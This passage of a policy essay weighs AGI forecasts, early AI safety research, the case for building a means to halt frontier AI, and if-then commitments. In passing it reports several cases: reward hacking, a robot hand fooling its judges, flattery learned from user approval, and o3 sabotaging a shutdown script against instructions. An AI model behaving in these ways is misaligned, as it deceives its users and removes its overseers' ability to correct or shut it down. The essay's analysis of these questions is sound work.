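The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same month, while crossing a London street. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him, he put the chance at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

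Yudkowsky is therefore right that Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that it could not be done, though we have this from Szilard's memory. It is less clear that Fermi forecast badly. Everything turned on how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom released, and Fermi later recalled that slightly different numbers would have made a chain reaction impossible. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. (Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had put nuclear power fifty years off as late as 1940, but he admitted that he had lost the source.)

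Fermi's response to his 10% estimate is more useful to this debate than the estimate itself. He joined the experiments that would settle the question. In the same year, he, Szilard and others privately agreed to delay publishing their findings, as he recounts in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*. Szilard remembered that both men had wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming it would work and taking precautions. The reactor ran in December 1942.

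Yudkowsky chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are wrong. Someone who wanted to show that experts expect technology too early could cite Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yudkowsky's cases still show that a technology can arrive soon even when an expert is confident it won't.

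### One question, two answers

Yudkowsky's best evidence that long forecasts rested on no model came from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report by Katja Grace and her colleagues on their 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 44 years for tasks and 121 for occupations (122 in the survey paper).

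Yudkowsky thought that this happens when people estimate something they can't estimate and also sense which answer is respectable. A more innocent explanation is the order of the questions. Grace and her colleagues asked about several particular jobs, then about one that would be automated especially late, and then about all occupations. Someone who has just given later and later dates for several jobs will naturally give an even later one for all occupations. On either explanation, the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

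The gap persisted in later rounds, as the combined forecasts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) show:

| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, researchers' estimates of when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every human task moved 13 years earlier, and their estimates for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts that shift this much are a poor basis for waiting until AGI is, say, ten years away, or for believing that it is close.

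### What trends can forecast

Sarah Constantin, who was then building applications of machine learning, wrote the most substantial early reply in the comments below Yudkowsky's essay. She accepted that useful safety research was already possible and did not dispute that there would be no fire alarm. But she thought he gave too little weight to ordinary evidence. A secret laboratory might always be far ahead of the published work, but seeing no sign of one is still weak evidence that there isn't one. New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, and she would have expected more of them to impress her if hidden research were far ahead.

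She also had positive reasons to think AGI was distant. AI was improving one field at a time, in proportion to computing power, and systems were very bad at applying what they had learned in one area to another. She was confident that nobody would build strong AI within five to ten years using only ideas published by 2017.

The transformer was four months old when Yudkowsky's essay appeared, though developers have since added many other ideas to it. Whether the resulting models are strong AI depends on the definition. Ord mentions the argument, in a February 2026 *Nature* article, that they already count as AGI, though his own standard is somewhat stricter. Constantin was right that performance followed computing power, but she underestimated how much computing power alone would improve it.

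Her observation also points to a weakness in the comparison with the die, since past rolls of a die don't help predict the next one. If AI improves steadily with computing power, people can learn from waiting, because each year shows where the trend is heading. METR's time-horizon chart now gives forecasters such a trend, which nobody had in 2017. But they can use it to predict only what the chart measures, as Fithian's and Naam's criticisms show.

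Forecasts of AGI have gone wrong in both directions. On Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from the public, the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to Ord. If the first figure had been right, it would have fallen by only about five. Some forecasts of an early arrival have since moved later, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He once gave 2027 as his median date for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote workers, and in early 2026 his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects slower progress, but his forecasts have moved earlier, and his median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In January 2025 Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything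 would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, a forecast that could still prove right.

Each of these people is less certain than a single date suggests. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that the event would come after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

Ord reaches the same practical conclusion as Yudkowsky without relying on the claim that forecasting is hopeless. He writes that uncertainty does not entitle ministers to believe whichever credible timeline they prefer, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not carry on as if it won't. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI arrives, when only hasty and blunt responses will be possible, so ministers who wait for certainty are choosing those responses.

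Trends in AI capabilities can give a year or two of warning that models will soon have a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software. That may be enough time to bring in a rule that officials have already drafted, but probably not enough to set up and staff the agency that would enforce it. How much warning people need depends on lead time, the time between deciding to build a safeguard and having one that works.

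Even sceptics now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "short timelines" once meant ten to twenty years, which people took as a reason to start at once because preparing could take that long. Many people who expect slow progress now give that same range. Anyone who accepted the earlier argument for starting at once should therefore accept it even if the sceptics' forecasts are right.

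### Whether early work is wasted

Ng would reply that early work aims at the wrong systems, however short the time. Ord took this objection seriously three years before Yudkowsky's essay, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where he asked when an hour of work does the most good.

He called the main reason to delay "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant threats only vaguely. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another risk was more urgent, that a different part of the problem mattered, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, later work is worth more because it can use what people have learned in the meantime.

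But Ord also identified three kinds of work that benefit from an early start. The first, course-setting, means checking whether current efforts are heading in the right direction, since correcting them sooner saves more effort. The second, self-improvement, such as training or better management, brings benefits in all the years that remain. The third, growth, means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people early could well yield a hundred hours of their work.

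He also raised serial depth, though he was less sure about it. Some projects have stages that must be done in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. But the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while growth or course-setting might be worth ten times as much. If so, the work of two people putting in equal effort could differ in value by a factor of a hundred or more. He called these figures plausible but did not derive them from data. He allowed that some early research was worth doing for its side effects, because it could show whether a risk was real and win the respect of other academics.

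He wrote this when surveyed experts expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years, and he recommended spending about a decade on course-setting and growth before doing most of the specific research. That decade has passed, and his median forecast is now about twelve years away. By his own reasoning, nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to delay specific research than it was then.

Growing the field may still be worthwhile. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe around 2016, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have its effect. He sees a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. In a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival is more concrete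 and more neglected, but he still wanted a mix of early and late work.

Ord was writing about labour, but his distinctions also help sort the measures governments might take. He thought general-purpose resources, such as money and political influence, were least affected by nearsightedness. By the same logic, it makes sense to set up a technically competent agency or an incident register early, but not to adopt a rule that depends on one detail of today's models. The limits on training computation discussed earlier went out of date because they depended on such a detail.

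Ord's scheme and Yudkowsky's five reasons show that someone who waits for clear evidence may act too late, but they can't justify a restriction by themselves. Whether it is worth restricting developers now, when the danger may be decades away, also depends on how much harm the restriction would do.

### What became of early safety research

Ord guessed that specific early research would lose most of its value, and we can now compare that guess with what happened. Yudkowsky listed three research agendas as proof that useful work was already possible. One was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others. They discussed problems that future systems might have, often using the example of a cleaning robot. One problem was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. Reward hacking is now an everyday problem,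 though the cleaning robot never became important.

The most widely used result of this period is learning from human preferences, the method that Christiano and others tried on the backflipping robot and that OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT. Its main weakness was also visible in 2017, when a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked to the human judges as if it had succeeded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Training on users' approval was part of the cause.

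Some people concerned about AI risk think this method has done harm as well as good, because it made language models pleasant enough to sell and so drew money into the race to build better ones. Christiano discussed this objection in 2023 and still judged that the work had done more good than harm.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, had to change more. In 2017 Olah and two colleagues at Google published a way to generate the picture that most strongly activates a chosen part of an image-recognition network, a hint of what that part detects. Language models don't work with pictures, so researchers needed new techniques, but they still aimed to find internal features that people can recognise. In 2024 Olah's team at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the Claude models. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in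 almost everything it wrote. A year later Anthropic used related methods to check whether a new model could detect that it was being tested. Researchers still often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

MIRI's own research has been used least. Its researchers wanted a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason. In *Corrigibility* (2015), they and a colleague at Oxford tried to design an agent that would let people switch it off without trying to provoke the shutdown. None of the designs they examined met all their conditions. The work assumed an agent with an explicit formula for what it values. Language models have no such formula, so no leading company trains its models this way. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

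The problem has stayed relevant for longer than the mathematics. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Companies now use MIRI's word "corrigible" to describe how they want their models to behave. In this small sample of well-known cases, early researchers were better at picking problems than at solving them, which fits Ord's view that early research mainly helps to set the course.

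The early work also led to new organizations, with mixed results. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, whose model-testing team became METR, which now supplies much of the evidence in this debate. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers but also competes to build the most capable models.

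## The case for building the means to stop before deciding to stop

Ord's reasoning favours an early start on resources that will be useful whatever kind of AI arrives, and a stop mechanism may be one of them. Nobody has built one yet. The argument for doing so before deciding whether to halt frontier AI development runs:

1. The world may one day need to halt frontier AI development.
2. Nobody can build the means to do so at short notice.
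3. Building the means does not commit anyone to using them.
4. So governments should build them now, even if they doubt they will ever need them.

The main political appeal of building the means to stop before deciding to stop is that people can accept it while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is and whether a halt would be wise today.

### Which premise each critic denies

Few people rule out that a halt may one day be needed. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest, calling the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

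Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, is impatient with people who admit that humanity might need a halt to survive but still won't prepare for one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in futures where survival does require a halt.

The claim that nobody can build the means to stop quickly is easier to dispute, because governments improvised in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. These interventions kept finished models from customers, but they did not stop anyone from training the next model, and they did not apply to competitors abroad.

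The campaign group PauseAI points to another means of stopping that already exists. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced AI chips, and those machines have remote kill switches. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* says that, in some important ways, "the Pause button is already built". Disabling the machines would cut off the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running.

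Most serious objections are to premise 3. Critics doubt that anyone can build a powerful tool and leave it unused, and they worry about who would control it.

The conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that the benefits of having the option to stop outweigh its drawbacks. The largest drawback is the harm that a stop mechanism could do in the wrong hands. A remote switch for other people's data centres could do far more harm than a register of chips.

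### From MIRI to the companies' own staff

MIRI's Technical Governance Team calls the mechanism an "off switch" and expects people to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: it could build an off switch and eventually halt; the United States could race to superintelligence through a national project; governments could leave companies mostly alone, as they do now; or countries could hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher use their own judgement to rate each path's risk of loss of control, misuse, war and "lock-in", where society gets stuck with harmful values or rulers. They rate the off switch "low" on the first three risks and "mid" on lock-in, and give every other path at least one "high". They acknowledge that their favoured path is difficult to implement, delays the benefits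 of AI and is not a complete strategy.

Their proposed halt would last until AI researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without a catastrophe, which might take decades. They would like even people who reject all this to support the off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version from 2026, recommends starting with the off switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible, and calls it "uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology if it wants to. That is hard to dispute about humanity as a whole, but a particular government or agency would have to hold the switch, and people disagree sharply about which one they would trust.

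Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made the same case to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he concedes that the political will to restrain AI does not exist, but argues for building the capability anyway, "to have the option". He explains that an off switch would let governments impose fairly strenuous restrictions on the most powerful general systems without shutting down all AI development.

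PauseAI uses the argument to persuade people who are more hesitant about pausing than it is. It writes that some people think it is too early to press the pause button, though PauseAI does not, and points out that there is no button to press.

Many of the argument's newest supporters work for the companies that a halt would stop. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). Its 1,134 signatories at launch included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace"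 automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that he did not know whether or when slowing AI down would be necessary, but that having no plan for doing so would be negligent. His colleague Jason Wolfe wrote, "Maybe we never need to use it." Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes both remarks and a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn figures, that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed by the first evening, from nearly 10% at Anthropic to 2% at Google. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

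Mowshowitz thinks "pace" was a good word to choose, because many signatories would have refused to sign if the word had been "stop". Nate Soares of MIRI would have preferred an "option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". The difference matters less to the engineers and inspectors who would build the tools, because anyone who enforces a speed limit on AI development has to know who is training what and be able to stop those who exceed it.

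Carlsmith takes a position between MIRI and the letter. He names three "security factors" for developing advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new capabilities safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. The factors depend on one another. Safety research takes time, and if it isn't finished at one stage of AI development, someone has to be able to delay the next. Carlsmith calls preparing for this "building the brakes".

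He disagrees with MIRI about what the means to stop could achieve. He thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but he doubts it could do so for decades. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips, and that research is much harder to police. He would therefore use the time for alignment research, much of it done by AI systems. He wants a regulator that can approve or halt development at each new level of capability, rather than one long pause after which the race resumes as before. He also rejects the idea that safety researchers should drop technical work to campaign for a ban.

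### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have had a stop mechanism of this kind for decades. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. American exchanges then had no rule for halting the whole market. Hong Kong's exchange improvised by closing for the rest of the week, and when it reopened the following Monday, shares lost about a third of their value that day.

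A presidential task force recommended in January 1988 that American markets agree on automatic trading halts, known as circuit breakers, and by October they had done so. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading nationwide for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

In March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic, the index fell 7% on four separate days. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and no official had to decide during a panic whether the fall was bad enough. The index still finished 12% down on one of those days, so the episode is better evidence that the breakers work when triggered than that they calm investors.

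The example supports premise 3, since over the previous three decades the breakers had stopped the American market on only one day, in 1997. It also supports making the rules in calm times, when nobody yet knows whose shares will be falling. But rules made in calm times are not always good. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed the market for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The breaker closed the market that same day and again three days later. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the breaker could lock them in, and the regulator suspended it on the night of the second closure.

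The analogy is weakest on timing. The exchanges built their circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, and waiting was tolerable because the market recovered within two years. If societies usually build safeguards only after a disaster, advocates of an AI stop mechanism are asking for an exception. They can answer that loss of control might leave nobody able to learn from it, which is a good reason to want the exception but doesn't make it more likely.

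An exchange also has an easier job. It can stop trading on its own computers, and it has a price index that everyone accepts, whereas an AI halt would have to cover rival companies in rival countries without any agreed measure of danger. A 15-minute trading halt ends automatically, but the proposed halts to AI development are longer, and it is much harder to write a rule for when they should end.

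### Who could order a stop

The letter's signatories do not say who should have the authority to slow AI development. The other proposals are more specific but differ in how much power they give and to whom. Amodei's plan, as summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would bind only the frontier companies.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | What they could stop |
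|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Governments acting together, though the United States might pause alone first | Frontier AI development everywhere |
| PauseAI | A licensing authority that holds cryptographic keys to AI chips, with an international body to enforce a pause | Any use of the chips that needs a licence |
| Amodei | Regulators, with a qualified agency, such as the US government's CAISSI, setting the thresholds | The training, internal use or release of a particular model |
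| Carlsmith | A regulator within each country, with no settled answer for rival countries | A company's next dangerous step, until it shows that the step is safe |

In MIRI's version, a disaster that the United States or the wider world recognised as a warning could lead to a short pause, during which governments could agree on a long moratorium. MIRI adds that governments might also act before any disaster, since they may not get a warning.

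### The objection from power

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control its kill switch. He concluded that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Like Ng, he expects the leading companies to write rules that shut out newcomers.

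In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei asks for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions. That addresses the concern that officials will act on whims better than the concern that the companies will capture the regulator.

Carlsmith takes the risk of concentrating power more seriously than most supporters of a stop mechanism do, and calls it his main worry about restraint. He is fairly relaxed about regulators within a country, because the power to stop a technology need not come with control of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground aircraft without building any. Between countries, stopping AI is hard to separate from controlling it, because no neutral body exists to enforce a stop. Countries might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might use its AI to gain military supremacy and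 impose restraint on everyone else. Either would concentrate far more power than an aviation regulator has.

MIRI is less worried, although its two documents differ in emphasis. Barnett and Scher gave the off switch a "mid" risk of lock-in in 2025, while the 2026 summary calls the risk of authoritarian lock-in "relatively low" if countries build the switch together. MIRI thinks the danger is much greater if a halt comes after one country has gained a decisive lead. This is another argument for starting early, but it depends on cooperation that nobody has yet achieved.

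Supporters can also reply that unrestrained development concentrates power in whichever company or government reaches superintelligence first. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their decisions, and setting an expiry date for their powers. With those safeguards, a domestic regulator looks no more dangerous than those that already oversee drugs and nuclear power. PauseAI's single authority with keys to the chips looks more dangerous, because whoever controlled it could switch off the chips of competitors and critics as easily as those of dangerous projects.

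### Stopping too readily

An official who allows a disaster loses their job, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a medicine came too late. So even an honest regulator has a reason to stop too often and restart too late. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter, posting as viemccoy, also promised to fight against "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed".

Carlsmith tries to estimate how long a halt would do more good than harm. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both ordinary death and these other threats, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by enough to compensate. The reduction must exceed about 0.1 percentage points if one counts the survival of civilisation, or about 1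 point if one counts the lives of people now alive. He thinks the early years of a halt would easily achieve this, because researchers would solve the easier problems first, but that later years might not. He therefore criticises advocates who would lift a halt only after something like a formal proof of safety, since waiting for proof could do more harm than good if the remaining risk is falling slowly.

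This calculation assumes that someone can end the halt when the balance shifts, and Carlsmith explains why ending it might be harder than starting it. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a neutral regulator and keep its methods secret from competitors. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and the United States would assume that anything the staff saw would reach China. The countries could share their secrets, which they would be very reluctant to do, or keep the halt in place.

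The objection is therefore stronger against a long international halt than against a domestic regulator. It is also a reason to write the rules for restarting alongside the rules for stopping. American circuit breakers suggest that people can go years without using a stop mechanism, but in that case they knew from the start that each halt would end.

### False comfort

Soares welcomed the letter but worried that phrases such as "develop security measures" would let readers believe that ordinary techniques can handle the problem. If politicians believe that the means to stop are coming, they may see less need to slow down, and companies can sign a letter about pacing while they continue to race.

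The companies' first measures give this worry some support. In autumn 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, built by people who want an immediate pause. Still, the gap between six weeks and two or three days is large enough that nobody should judge a measure by how big a sacrifice it seems.

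The false comfort of having a way to stop does the most harm if it prevents a halt that would otherwise have happened. Lifland and PauseAI have reason to fear this because they want to pause now. People who think an immediate halt is politically impossible have less reason to fear it, since the companies are already racing without a stop mechanism.

Testing the mechanism for stopping would help show whether people can rely on it. Anthropic has begun an experiment in which it must wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Lifland values this partly as practice. A short trial stop at all the companies would be more informative, because it would show which of them had kept working.

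### If nobody presses it

A stop mechanism is useless if everyone with access to it has a stronger reason to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, and that no company can risk slowing down alone. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its own rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

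In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that AI development may be different, because each side's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, you face a 50% chance of extinction if you rush to superintelligence first, a 60% chance if your rival gets there first, and a 10% chance if you both go slowly. If your rival is rushing, you do better to rush too. If your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and only a very valuable victory would justify that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

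In such a game, much of a stop mechanism's effect could come from changing what each player expects the others to do. A company that would never stop alone might agree to stop if it could see that its competitors had stopped too. So the signatories want a mechanism because of the pressure to race, which critics cite as the reason nobody would use it. But this reply applies only to players who believe in the danger. Carlsmith concedes that a government that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever the others do, and won't want an agreement.

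Critics who expect governments to overuse the power to stop AI development and critics who expect them never to use it may both be right, in different cases. A government might readily halt a foreign competitor or an unpopular company but refuse to halt its own leading laboratories when the danger is real. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post doubted that the letter would influence Washington at all. He compared its signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little say in what happened to the weapons.

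Under most of these proposals, President Trump's administration would have made the American part of the decision in 2026, and Trump had dismissed Amodei's appeal for a slowdown. But if MIRI is right that a stop mechanism takes years to build, the first president able to use it may well be one of his successors.

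## The case for agreeing on triggers in advance

Those who have the means to stop must also decide when to use them. American stock exchanges agreed in advance how far prices must fall before trading halts, and if-then commitments apply the same idea to AI. A company or government promises that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, it will delay the model's release or further development until specified protections are in place.

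Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. In 2024 he wrote the standard introduction to it, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, for the Carnegie Endowment, and he later led the rewriting of Anthropic's version.

### From a test to a required step

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and very few of those would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone. His "if" is therefore a "tripwire" capability. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

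The most direct test would be to let such people try, half of them with the model and half without, but that would mean making real weapons. A safer study could have novices carry out the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. Even this is slow and expensive. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%, researchers would need at least 29 novices using the model, and all of them would have to fail. Most developers therefore start with a much easier test, such as questions about biology and chemistry. If the model answers worse than people do without AI, it is probably far from the tripwire, and the developer doesn't need to do anything more. If it answers well, the developer needs a harder test to show that the model is still safe.

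The "then" has two parts. The developer may release the model only with safeguards that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and it must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A "red team" tests the safeguards by trying to break them, and they pass only if the team fails. A developer that cannot provide both protections should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky therefore expects that a developer without them would have to pause further development when early tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

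Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, followed this example with six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

### What each side gets

Karnofsky calls agreeing on triggers in advance "an appealing compromise". People who think the danger is close expect it to bring in strong protections soon, while people who think it is distant or imaginary expect it to require little more than some tests, so neither group has to persuade the other. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions based on speculation, but under this arrangement the expensive protections are required only after a test result triggers them. It also responds to Yudkowsky's complaint that people who say "later" keep saying it, because they have to define "later" in advance.

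Triggers are also easier to agree on early, before any model has the capability in question. A company about to release a model worth billions of dollars has a strong reason to find fault with a test that the model has just failed.

Triggers could also save time. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observed that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. If Congress has already written the trigger into law, officials can act on a test result without waiting for another vote.

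The weakness of the compromise is that each side accepts it expecting to win. Once models come near the tripwire, the people who thought they were agreeing to a few tests discover that they agreed to something expensive, and they then have the most reason to reopen the terms. Even a company that takes the danger seriously may want to do so, as Anthropic did.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic (2023) was the first company to adopt such a policy, which it called the Responsible Scaling Policy. By 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with similar policies.

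Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic, which compared this process to building an aeroplane while flying it, had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

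The policy's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could build them before it could meet the safety rules for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

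Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one company pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and continuing.

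The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It largely keeps Karnofsky's weapons example, with Anthropic still promising to maintain or improve its level 3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own promises and its recommendations for the industry differ more at the highest threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not do catastrophic harm by stealing the weights. Anthropic itself promises research into better security, detailed logs of its AI development and published reports, but does not guarantee safety.

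*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, but its authors' first reaction was "rather negative".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky takes much of the responsibility for the change and defends it. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and blames the company for that. He also thinks some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work.

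He had foreseen the problem with competitors in 2024, when he suggested that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause allowing a company to stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building more capable models. Version 3.0 goes further. An escape clause keeps a company bound until a rival does this, but Anthropic now promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too, so it is not bound while it is unsure about them.

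Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports cannot block a release. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky counts this as an advantage, and it does make employees more likely to write honestly, since they don't have to worry that doing so will stop a product. But this argument is awkward for supporters of triggers, because if people soften findings that have consequences, they will also soften test results that can trigger a pause.

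Revisions can also make a policy stricter. Anthropic revised its policy again in April 2026, giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. By 8 July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Karnofsky warned from the beginning that thresholds might look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning, so a policy that never changed would be a bad sign. Dropping the pause pledge was different, because the main reason Anthropic gave concerned its competitors and had little to do with what it had learned about the danger.

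### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, as Karnofsky's Carnegie paper describes it, rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if the risk was high or lower.

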